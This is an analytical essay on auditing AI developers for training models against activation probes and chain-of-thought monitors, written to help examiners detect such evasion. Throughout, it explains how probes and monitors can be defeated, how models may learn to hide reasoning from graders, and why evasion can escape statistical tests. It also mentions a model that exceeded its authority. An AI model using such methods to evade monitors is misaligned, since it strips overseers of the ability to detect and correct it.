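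Their test doesn't depend on how similar two unrelated models normally are. This matters because they also found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than like models derived from them. However, the exact false-positive rate applies only to the claim that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. An examiner of probes would have a comparable guarantee only if someone chose the probes at random.

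### Ten probes, five drawn by lot

Suppose an outside body fits ten harmfulness probes at the same layer of a model, each on a random sample of the same labelled prompts. It freezes the probes, picks five at random and gives those to the developer, who then trains an update. The body then runs all ten probes on the old and new versions and records how far each probe's average score has fallen, in standard deviations of its original scores. The following results are hypothetical.

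| Probes | Fall in average score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 1.9, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.50 |
| Withheld | 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.76 |

The disclosed probes fell further by an average of 0.74. If the disclosure had no effect on the training, the ten falls would have been the same whichever five probes the lot had picked. There are 252 ways to choose five probes from ten, and all were equally likely. Only one of them puts the five largest falls in the disclosed group, so the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%, the smallest this design can produce. If the probes that fell by 1.2 and 1.1 had swapped groups, two of the 252 choices would have given a difference at least as large as the one observed, and the p-value would be 0.8%.

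An examiner who raises the alarm only at 1/252 can know, without testing any benign models, that the false-positive rate is at most 0.4%. The calculation relies only on the draw, so the ten probes don't have to be independent or equally robust, though the test will detect more if they are equally robust.

The guarantee holds only if the outside body fixes the ten probes and the measurement first, then draws five at random and keeps the other five secret. If the withheld probes leak, the developer can train against all ten, and the difference disappears. Secrecy also mattered in the simulated audits in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, where a party that knew which rounds the auditor would check escaped detection for all 12 rounds, while parties that didn't know were caught after about one or two.

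The disclosure also mustn't affect the training in some innocent way. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with a hypothetical model that never trained on the Harry Potter books. Even if J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, the model would favour "Harry Potter" over the other names in the draw, because the name appears so often elsewhere on the web. Similarly, a developer who receives five probes might look for harmful prompts that the probes miss and write safety data about them. The resulting model would depend on which probes were drawn, even though nothing in its training rewarded a lower probe score. The developer could agree not to use the disclosed probes until training is over. An alarm would then suggest a breach, but still wouldn't show how the developer had used the probes.

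The design could also miss many cases of training against probes, so a high p-value can't clear a developer. When Wehner and Fritz trained against ten probes at once, the targeted probes lost barely more AUC than the held-out ones. Shire and Kim cite work in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade monitors it had never encountered. In either case, the withheld probes could fall almost as far as the disclosed ones. A developer who trained against its own probe would not particularly affect the disclosed five. Refitting the ten probes on the new model would probably erase any difference between the two groups, because refitting restored the probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

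Multiple comparisons also become a problem again if regulators use the design widely. If 100 developers all ignored their probes, there would be a 33% chance that at least one got a p-value of 1/252.

Nobody can hold this draw for a model that has already been trained, but an examiner can sometimes use a random choice that the developer made earlier. If the developer fitted its probe on a random sample of prompts, the examiner can fit 99 more with the same code and fresh samples from the same collection. If the update had nothing to do with the original probe or its particular sample, the original has a 1% chance of falling furthest among the 100. This version of the sibling-probe comparison therefore has a known false-positive rate. It fails if the developer fitted several probes and kept the best, unless the examiner selects the siblings in the same way. It also fails if the developer reused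 the original probe's sample of prompts for ordinary safety training.

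## How much should an unusual reading change the examiner's mind?

If a developer has fine-tuned a model, a failed probe should barely raise the examiner's suspicion of anti-probe training, because ordinary fine-tuning makes so many probes fail. The same failure is stronger evidence if the developer only quantized the model. The examiner's conclusion also depends on how common anti-probe training is, which nobody knows. Developers have disclosed some related cases, mostly accidents involving a model's written reasoning, but these don't show how common it is.

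### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If 1 model in 100 underwent anti-probe training, the odds for a randomly chosen model are 1 to 99. When the examiner takes a reading, such as a failed probe, the odds change as follows:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(reading | anti-probe training) / P(reading | benign updates)

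P(reading | benign updates) is the probability of getting that reading from a model that has had only benign updates. When the reading is an alarm, the numerator is the test's sensitivity (the share of anti-probe models it flags) and the denominator is its false-positive rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability. For example, odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, become 0.25/1.25, which is 20%.

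The odds before the reading usually come from the base rate. An examiner who has a reason to suspect a particular model, such as a complaint from an employee, can start with higher odds.

### A thousand models

Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 models and flags each one whose frozen probe's AUC has fallen by at least 0.05. Assume that 90% of the models that underwent anti-probe training show such a drop. The false-positive rates below are how often large drops occurred in Duan's benchmark, 43.3% after LoRA fine-tuning and 1.9% after quantization.

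| Base rate | Benign update | Anti-probe models with a failed probe | Benign models with a failed probe | Probability of anti-probe training after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | LoRA | 9 of 10 | 429 of 990 | 2% |
| 1% | Quantization | 9 of 10 | 19 of 990 | 32% |
| 10% | LoRA | 90 of 100 | 390 of 900 | 19% |
| 10% | Quantization | 90 of 100 | 17 of 900 | 84% |

The likelihood ratio is about 2.1 for the fine-tuned models and 47 for the quantized ones, whatever the base rate. At the quantized models' 1.9% false-positive rate and a 1% base rate of anti-probe training, a failed probe means a 32% chance that the model was trained that way. Out of 1,000 models, about 19 benign ones would fail, along with at most ten trained against probes. An examiner who looked only at the false-positive rate might mistakenly put the chance at 98%.

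These inputs are only illustrative. Duan's rates are for probe cells, and the rate for whole models is unknown. Even for cells, his 95% interval for quantization runs from 1.18% to 3.07%, and that range alone could put the 32% anywhere from 23% to 44%.

The 90% sensitivity is invented and may be far too high, because training against a fixed probe may hardly lower the probe's AUC. In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning experiment, the AUC fell too little to count as a big drop.

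Despite this uncertainty, the likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the false-positive rate, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. For LoRA that limit is 2.3, so even a test that caught every case of anti-probe training would raise a 1% probability to only 2.3%. For a personal-information probe, which had a big drop in more than 80% of Duan's fine-tuning cells, the limit is about 1.2, so its failure after a fine-tune is almost no evidence of anti-probe training.

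### The same arithmetic for lie detectors

Government agencies faced this problem when they used polygraphs to look for spies among their own staff. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the results of screening 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research supported, and compares a sensitive threshold with a strict one. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the report's counts.

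| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 51 |

At the strict threshold, a failed polygraph is about as strong evidence as the failed probe on a quantized model in the first example. Yet 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal, because only one employee in a thousand is a spy, and eight of the ten spies pass.

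An agency that acted on the sensitive test would have to investigate about 1,600 people or, as the National Research Council put it, stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees. The committee advised agencies that used polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

The committee also expected polygraphs to do worse in real use than in the studies, which mostly staged mock crimes with little at stake. It worried that spies, who have the strongest motive to beat the test, might learn how. An examiner should have similar doubts about a test's sensitivity if it was measured on models that researchers openly trained against a probe, because a developer who wants to pass will choose training that the test tends to miss.

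### An update the developer left out

The 32% figure assumes that the developer only quantized the model. Suppose that the developers of 1,000 models all report only quantization. As before, ten of the models underwent anti-probe training, but one in five of the other 990 was also fine-tuned, and the developer forgot or didn't bother to report it.

| What happened | Models | Failed probes | Share of all failures |
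|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-probe training | 10 | 9 | 8% |
| Quantization only | 792 | 15 | 14% |
| Unreported fine-tune, then quantization | 198 | 86 | 78% |

The examiner has to average the false-positive rate over the possible histories, giving each the weight it had before anyone looked at the probe:

0.8 × 1.9% + 0.2 × 43.3% = 10.2%

The likelihood ratio falls from 47 to about 9, and the probability of anti-probe training falls from 32% to 8%. At a 10% base rate, that probability falls from 84% to 50%. Even if only one benign model in 20 had an unreported fine-tune, the 32% would drop to 19%. An unreported fine-tune is the most probable explanation for a failure in the table, at 78%, although models with one make up only a fifth of the total.

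The sensitivity is an average too. A developer might train against a fixed probe, or might only use a probe to choose between finished models. Suppose these two kinds of anti-probe cases are equally common, the test catches 90% of the first kind, and models of the second kind fail it no more often than other quantized models. The overall sensitivity is 46%, which roughly halves the likelihood ratio.

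### Several signs from one cause

A suspicious model often shows more than one odd sign, but multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence if the signs tend to occur together. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 models underwent anti-probe training. A probe's detection rate has halved in eight of the ten and in 198 of the 990 benign models, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The average score for harmful prompts has fallen in the same number of models in each group, so its ratio is also 4. Multiplying the two gives 16, which would raise the probability of anti-probe training from 1% to 14%.

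But lower scores are usually why detection has halved, so the two signs mostly appear in the same models. Suppose scores have fallen in seven of the eight anti-probe models with halved detection, and in 158 of the 198 benign ones. Then 165 models have both signs, and seven of them, or 4.2%, underwent anti-probe training, compared with 3.9% of all the models with halved detection.

The correct calculation uses the second sign's likelihood ratio among models that already show the first:

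combined ratio = 4 × (7/8) / (158/198) ≈ 4.4

Failures on different models can overlap in a similar way. About three-quarters of the cells where Duan saw a big drop under either LoRA or QLoRA had one under both. He suggests that some combinations of monitor and layer are vulnerable under many kinds of fine-tuning. So if the same probe fails on two of a developer's models, the second failure may only confirm that the probe is fragile.

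### How much is a clean result worth?

An examiner may also find that the old probe still works. The likelihood ratio for this result is the share of anti-probe models that pass, divided by the share of benign models that pass:

ratio for a pass = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The next table shows how the invented sensitivity affects both results for fine-tuned models, at a 10% base rate.

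| Assumed sensitivity | Ratio for a failure | Probability after a failure | Ratio for a pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 19% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 11% | 0.88 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.46 | 5% | 1.4 | 14% |

A working probe looks very reassuring if the sensitivity is 90%, but it barely changes the odds if the sensitivity is 50%. At 20%, ordinary fine-tuning would break probes more often than anti-probe training does, so a working probe would be slightly more suspicious than a failed one. An examiner who doesn't know the sensitivity therefore can't be sure whether a failed probe should raise or lower the odds of anti-probe training.

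A clean result can also rule out one version of a suspicion but not another. For example, during reinforcement learning at OpenAI, some graders (language models that score another model's work to help set its reward) could read the chain of thought, the text in which the model being trained works through a problem before it answers. This could teach the model to leave out reasoning that the graders would mark down. OpenAI investigated and found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well its models' reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant.

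In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety research organization Redwood Research considers these checks moderately strong evidence because a large effect would have shown up. But suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while both of OpenAI's checks came out clean. The clean results therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for this narrower suspicion.

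The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the imagined penalty would have applied to about 15 episodes in every million. Redwood notes that this could still be more training than most published experiments on the subject have used, because commercial training runs are so large. Overall, the reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident raised.

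### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own safety reports are the obvious place to look for a base rate. Anthropic addressed probes explicitly in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it does not train against monitoring of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. Both concern chains of thought:

- Some of the supervised fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, which had passed through filters that could read the chain of thought.
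- A technical error let the code that assigns rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These involved using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks and a few science and engineering problems.

The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic is uncertain how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

Anthropic's monitors can also influence training indirectly, because the company sometimes acts on findings from its monitors and audits, for instance by adding training data. To avoid teaching a model merely to satisfy a monitor, it turns the finding into a separate simple test, develops the fix against that test, and takes the training data from a third source. After seeing Mythos Preview exceed its authority in early internal use, its developers added training environments that penalized this behaviour.

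Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two further cases at Anthropic. In Opus 4, the chain of thought reached the reward process, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. In Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work, but it affected three models.

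In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed the grading accident, which it had found by building a system to search its past training runs for such mistakes. Until then, outsiders had reasonably but wrongly taken the lack of reported cases as a sign that there were none.

Some developers of open-weight models describe such training as part of their normal method. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* covers six of these models. DeepSeek-R1's developers gave the chain of thought to a reward model for harmlessness, and MiniMax-M1's developers trained the chain of thought heavily against a reward model. The published descriptions of Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Llama Nemotron and Kimi K2 don't make clear whether a reward model was given the chain of thought.

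These cases all involve text, so they are only an analogy for probes. Code that reads a chain of thought can get into the reward by accident because the text is already in the transcript, whereas a probe needs access to activations, which someone would normally have to connect on purpose. An 8% error rate for text therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for probes. The cases still show that a developer can be unaware of what entered its own training, so an examiner shouldn't treat a sincere denial as proof.

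Ordinary training can also weaken this kind of monitoring, even when the reward doesn't include a monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. An outsider who saw only this improvement might wrongly suspect that someone had trained the model against a monitor.

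Some researchers openly use probes in training, as Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire did to reduce false claims. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes a later Goodfire project in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and a file of answers, and told the models not to open the file. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time, so the researchers used a probe to penalize cheating. They had tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest commercial ones.

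### Why the disclosures don't give a base rate

Public disclosures cannot establish a base rate, because they give neither the number of cases nor the number of models those cases were drawn from. An outsider can count a case only after a developer has looked for the problem, recognized it and decided to publish it. Companies that search carefully and report openly will therefore appear to have more cases than companies that do neither, and anyone hiding anti-probe training would try to avoid being counted.

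Developers also draw the line in different places. Anthropic listed filtered transcripts as an exception to its policy. DeepSeek filtered its own training examples for readability and rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language. One researcher might count both as training against the chain of thought, while another would count only a reward for hiding bad intentions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends not training chains of thought to "look nice", but qualifies this with "all else equal" and "where appropriate", which leaves similar room for judgement.

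The hardest cases to classify would be those where a probe influences training indirectly. If a developer notices a high probe score, investigates and adds new training data, the probe has influenced the model, but the data may reward better behaviour without rewarding a lower score. If developers routinely investigate high scores, the base rate of anti-probe training could depend heavily on whether such cases count.

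In the open-weight survey, the resulting range is wide even for the simpler question of whether a reward model read the chain of thought. Two of the six developers said yes and the other four cases were unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. More careful statistics can't narrow that range, because the information is missing.

There are also too few developers to estimate a base rate. Anthropic's 8% error affected three models, but it was one mistake by one company, so counting it three times would exaggerate the evidence. Anthropic's statement that it didn't train against activation monitoring also covers only one company. Even if the statement were complete and Anthropic were a random draw from all developers, finding no cases in a sample of one would exclude only base rates above 95%.

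The base rate will also change over time. According to the forum post *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire has begun a private trial of a training platform called Silico and has used it to reproduce its method of rewarding models with probes. If such tools become popular, a base rate estimated from today's models would soon be too low. The base rate would also vary between groups of models, because a customer-service company that adapts a public model is less likely to have a probe in its training code than a laboratory that studies interpretability.

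### A verdict, a ratio or a range?

Since the base rate is unknown, an examiner could leave it out and report only the likelihood ratio. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence: A Metrological Perspective (2016)*, Lund and Iyer describe this as the current thinking among many leading figures in forensic science. The expert evaluates the evidence, and the decision-maker combines that evaluation with everything else they know.

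This division of labour would suit audits of models. Suppose an examiner reports a ratio of 47 for a failed probe on a quantized model. A regulator who screens every new release and assumes a 1% base rate would conclude there is a 32% chance that the model was trained against the probe. An investigator who started at 50%, because an employee had complained, would arrive at 98%. A verdict of "trained against the probe" alone would be of little use to either, because they couldn't tell how much of it came from the measurement and how much from the examiner's assumptions.

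Lund and Iyer object that a likelihood ratio is personal because it depends on how the expert models the evidence. Another expert with the same data can calculate a different one. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence: A Closer Look* (2017), they argue that Bayesian theory tells people how to update their own beliefs but gives a juror no reason to adopt an expert's ratio. Others disagree. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) cites a published response by Gittelson and colleagues and a paper whose title calls uncertainty about a likelihood ratio an illusion.

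The objection seems especially strong for probes. An examiner who has never seen a representative set of models trained against probes must make up the sensitivity, so the ratio is partly made up too. An invented base rate makes this worse. A result such as "32%" looks like a measurement, and people may remember it after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it.

But an examiner who avoids numbers still makes these assumptions. Anyone who calls a failed probe damning has assumed that benign updates rarely cause such failures. If the examiner writes down the assumed rate, the developer can at least dispute it.

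To do this without claiming to know the exact ratio, Lund and Iyer propose that the expert state which assumptions seem reasonable and report the whole range of ratios those assumptions allow. The illustrative ranges below use sensitivities from 20% to 90% and Duan's confidence intervals for the false-positive rates.

| What the examiner assumes about the benign updates | Lowest ratio for a failed probe | Highest ratio |
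|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Quantization, with no unreported fine-tune | 6.5 | 76 |
| Quantization, with up to a 20% chance of an unreported fine-tune | 1.7 | 76 |

With base rates between 1% and 10%, the last row gives a probability of anti-probe training from about 2% to 89%. That range is too wide to support an accusation. The examiner should first ask about an unreported fine-tune, because excluding one would raise the lowest ratio nearly fourfold. For the fine-tuned model, the range of ratios includes 1, so the examiner should report that the failed probe doesn't favour either explanation.

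## If a model was trained against a probe, was it meant to hide something?

Proof that a developer trained a model against a probe would not show that the developer meant to hide anything. Researchers have trained models this way to make them fairer or to improve their performance on unfamiliar data, and some safety methods change what a probe can detect without using a probe. An examiner who alleges deliberate obfuscation needs evidence of the developer's purpose, and most of that evidence will have to come from records and witnesses.

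### Training a model to ignore who wrote the text

A lender may not want its software to use an applicant's race. Leaving race off the form isn't enough, because a model can often infer it from the applicant's writing. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested a possible remedy on Twitter messages.

An encoder converted each message into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict something about the message, such as whether its tone was positive. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group from the same vector. The adversary learned to get the attribute right while the encoder learned to make it fail:

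encoder's loss = error on the main task − adversary's error

Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces an error. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder's weights move to increase the adversary's error. The technique comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), where the adversary guesses which of two sources an example came from. The aim was to find features that work on data from both sources.

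Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries ended up at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The researchers then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished encoder's vectors. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on vectors from an encoder that had no adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
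|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth for gender. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should rely on the method to remove such attributes.

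Adversarial training to remove an attribute from an encoder's activations is anti-probe training, because the adversary is a small classifier that reads those activations and the encoder is rewarded when the classifier fails. Afterward, the original classifier finds nothing but a new one still works, which is also the result someone trying to evade a probe would want. But the people who use this method want to keep the attribute out of a decision, so they would prefer the new classifier to fail as well.

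Later methods have the same weakness to varying degrees. One of them fits a linear classifier to the activations, removes the direction it used, and repeats this until linear classifiers fail, but a nonlinear classifier may still succeed. For example, if one group's activations lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and the other group's at −1 and 1, a linear probe on that direction has an AUC of 0.5, but a classifier that squares the values separates the groups perfectly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that nonlinear classifiers can partly recover attributes even after more compute-intensive methods that retrain the language model itself, and they propose a method to fix this. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether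 an attribute has been removed or has only become harder to recover.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) warns that a probe also picks up features that merely correlate with its concept. Training a model against a race probe might therefore disturb a dialect probe too, and an examiner could mistake this for an attempt to disable several monitors.

### Sending harmful activations somewhere else

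Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed a safety method that interrupts a model when it starts to write something harmful. During training, they run harmful replies through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, then penalize any similarity between the two activations:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine of new and original activations)

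The loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the original one. Later layers then lack the input they need to continue the harmful reply. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. The method reduced compliance with harmful requests across a range of attacks by an average of 87% in a Mistral model and 90% in Llama 3 8B.

An examiner would find the internals of circuit-breaker models very unusual. When Zou and colleagues gave a circuit-breaker version of Llama the opening of a harmful reply, the cosine similarity between its activations and the original model's changed sharply starting at layer 10, the earlier of the two layers they had trained on. The activations often became much larger in norm too, although the loss doesn't require this.

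The loss also doesn't determine how an old probe's score changes. Suppose a harmful reply has the activation (3, 1) and the probe's score is the first number, 3. The activations (−1, 3) and (10, −30) are both at right angles to the original, so both satisfy the loss, but the first lowers the score to −1 and the second raises it to 10.

This training uses no probe, so it is a benign update under the definitions used here. Zou and colleagues also built harmfulness probes as an alternative safeguard. Across five types of attempt to get harmful replies from the Mistral model, a linear probe that halted such replies cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 19.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. They proposed using the two together, which suggests they were not trying to disable probes. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later found that the method's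 robustness may be overstated, because a modified attack succeeded every time. That result has no bearing on why anyone would install circuit breakers.

Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, can interfere with probes even more directly. Some methods train only on the model's output. Gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses as a comparison, lowers the probability of the text that the model should forget. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), instead trains on the activations:

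forget loss = average of ‖new activation − c·u‖²

The vector u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. Minimizing this loss moves activations on hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point, which makes them hard for later layers to use. As with circuit breakers, another loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a public chat model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. The researchers worried that the model might still hold the knowledge without revealing it in its answers, so they trained new linear probes to pick the right answer from its activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which they counted as a success. An examiner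 might find this result especially suspicious, because refitted probes usually regain their accuracy after fine-tuning or training against a probe, but an honest user of RMU hopes for the same result.

It is less clear whether the knowledge is really gone. *The WMDP Benchmark* takes the failed probes as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites Lucki and colleagues, who restored most of the hazardous abilities by briefly fine-tuning on unrelated examples and concluded that unlearning and safety fine-tuning mainly "obfuscate" knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five methods, including RMU, on a small Llama model and found that even benign retraining restored the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a somewhat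 more favorable result for RMU, whose model revealed hazardous knowledge less readily than the original in tests of free-form writing.

There is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning can bring hazardous knowledge back, but researchers in this field use "obfuscate" to describe an effect, not an intent to hide something. An examiner who fine-tunes a suspect model and sees this knowledge return may have found only the known weakness of a published safety method.

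### When the probe isn't in the loss

A probe can also affect a model without appearing in the reward code. The definition of anti-probe training covers selection, so a developer who trains several candidates and releases the one with the lowest probe score has trained against the probe. This holds even if the developer sees the probe as a safety test and wants the model that passes by the widest margin.

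Selection on its own usually lowers scores only slightly. If the candidates' average scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 will be 2.51 below. Suppose a model's average score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, where one unit is the spread of scores across harmless prompts. Choosing the lowest of ten then lowers the score by about 0.3 units. The developer would need to train millions of candidates to find one that scored a whole unit lower, which is roughly how far scores fell in Mistral's v0.2 release. But a developer who picks the lowest-scoring of ten checkpoints, continues training from it and repeats the process could lower the score by a whole unit in about four rounds, if the variation between checkpoints stayed the same.

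Filtering is harder to classify. A developer might use a probe on an old model to delete harmful passages from a collection of web pages, then train a new model on the rest. The probe has shaped the data, but training doesn't reward the new model for a lower probe score. If the developer instead has the model write many replies and trains it on those with low scores, the model learns to produce replies that the probe scores as harmless. This is selection again, much like the preference training in which Wehner and Fritz used a probe to choose between a model's replies.

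The reward can also come from a grader that resembles the probe. Developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that returns a single score. If the reward model and the model being trained share a base model, the reward model may rely on much the same features as a harmfulness probe, and training for a high reward could lower the probe's scores as a side effect. Most people would not call this anti-probe training, because no probe is involved. But the reward model's last layer is a linear classifier that reads activations, so someone could argue that it is a probe on a copy of the model. By that definition, ordinary RLHF would often count as anti-probe training, and the term would lose most of its usefulness.

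| Practice | Anti-probe training? |
|---|---|
| Adversarial removal of a protected attribute | Yes |
| Circuit breakers and RMU | No, but a definition that covered any loss on activations would include them |
| Releasing the candidate with the lowest probe score | Yes, by selection |
| Training on the model's own low-scoring replies | Yes, by selection |
| Filtering other text with a probe | Disputed |
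| Rewarding the model through a text grader with similar features | Disputed, though usually no |

An examiner who accuses a developer of training against a probe should therefore say which of these they mean. A developer might sincerely deny using probes in training because the only probe was in a data filter that another team built.

### Traces, activities and offences

The forensic hierarchy of propositions, which Cook, Evett and colleagues set out in 1998, helps distinguish these claims. Each level has a pair of competing claims, and Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, say that nobody can evaluate a finding in a balanced way without such a pair. In the table, the claims about activity in the DNA case come from that paper, and the other claims are illustrations.

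| Level | In a DNA case | In an audit of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The DNA is Mr A's, or it is someone else's | The activations moved unusually far, or they didn't |
| Activity | Mr A punched the victim, or he shook hands with the person who did | The developer trained against a probe, or made a benign update |
| Offence | Mr A committed an assault, or he acted lawfully | The developer wanted to hide something, or had another reason |

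Laboratories can now get a DNA profile from a trace too small to see, and people leave such traces everywhere. A profile that matches Mr A may be so rare that the DNA is almost certainly his. But his DNA could also have reached the victim through a handshake with the attacker, and the rarity of the profile doesn't help to show whether he attacked the victim or only shook the attacker's hand. The scientist needs to know how often DNA passes from hand to hand. Biedermann and colleagues warn that people who get no help with this question may wrongly treat the strength of the evidence about whose DNA it is as evidence about what that person did.

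An examiner of models makes the same mistake by treating a precisely measured fall in a probe's scores as strong evidence of anti-probe training.

The step from activity to offence is different, because more experiments on the trace may not help at all. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* points out that the two levels often differ only in intent or consent, about which biological results carry no information. Two developers who run the same code on the same data with the same random seed will get the same model, even if one wants to remove harmful behaviour and the other wants to conceal it. The probability that a model is a case of deliberate obfuscation is a product:

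P(obfuscation | internals) = P(anti-probe training | internals) × P(intent to hide | anti-probe training, internals)

Suppose an examiner is 90% sure that a developer trained against a probe, and thinks that 20% of developers who do so want to hide something. The examiner should then put the chance that this developer trained against the probe to hide something at 18%. Better measurements might raise the 90% to 99%, but that chance would still be only about 20%. To raise it further, the examiner needs evidence about the developer's intent.

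A model's internals may occasionally provide slight evidence of whether its developer meant to hide something. If the model's probe scores fell only on an outside auditor's secret set of prompts, fairness or safety would be a poor explanation. But that inference depends on knowing that the set was secret and that the developer had obtained it, neither of which can be read from the activations. Unchanged harmful behaviour is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because a sincere attempt at safety training can also leave the behaviour unchanged, as training against a fixed probe did in Zurich and Tübingen.

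As in a criminal case, the examiner should probably leave the final judgment about intent to a regulator or court, which can also hear from the developer's staff.

### What could show a purpose

Reward code is the most direct evidence that a model was trained against a probe. A line that subtracts a probe's score from the reward shows that the training process had access to a probe, and the configuration saved with a run shows whether that line was active and how much weight it had. Neither shows a motive, since Elazar and Goldberg's code would also contain a term that rewarded the encoder for defeating a classifier.

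Experiment records can be more revealing, because the tests a team chose suggest what it wanted to know. Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier after their adversary failed, and the RMU researchers probed their model for leftover knowledge, both to find out whether the information was gone. A team that only wanted to get past a particular probe would have little reason to run such tests, although a careless or hurried team might skip them too. It would be more telling if a team found that the harmful behaviour remained, kept the probe penalty anyway, and reported only the lower probe score.

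If access logs show that an engineer downloaded an auditor's probe the day before a training run that penalized its score, the penalty is less likely to have been an accident. But the engineer may have been trying to reduce the probe's false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The training data might settle the question. Penalizing the score only on harmless prompts would fit an attempt to reduce false alarms, but penalizing it on harmful replies without also discouraging those replies would not.

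Internal messages are the most likely place to find a stated purpose. "The auditor's probe keeps flagging us, so get the score under the threshold" suggests a different purpose from "the probe found a real problem, so see if we can train it out". But people joke, write loosely and disagree with one another in messages, and one engineer's wish to pass an audit does not establish that the company shared it. A developer might also train the model to pass because they believe the probe is wrong and the model is safe. They would not be hiding a defect they knew of, but they could still prevent the auditor from finding one. Some people would call that deliberate obfuscation and others recklessness, so an accuser should say which they mean.

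If a developer discloses before an examination that it trained against a probe, that is evidence against an intent to hide, at least for that probe, because the auditor can then rely on others. Silence is weaker evidence of an intent to hide, because developers keep many details of their training private for commercial reasons. A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence, provided the person who gave it knew the truth, since a developer may not know what entered its own training, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's grading accidents showed.

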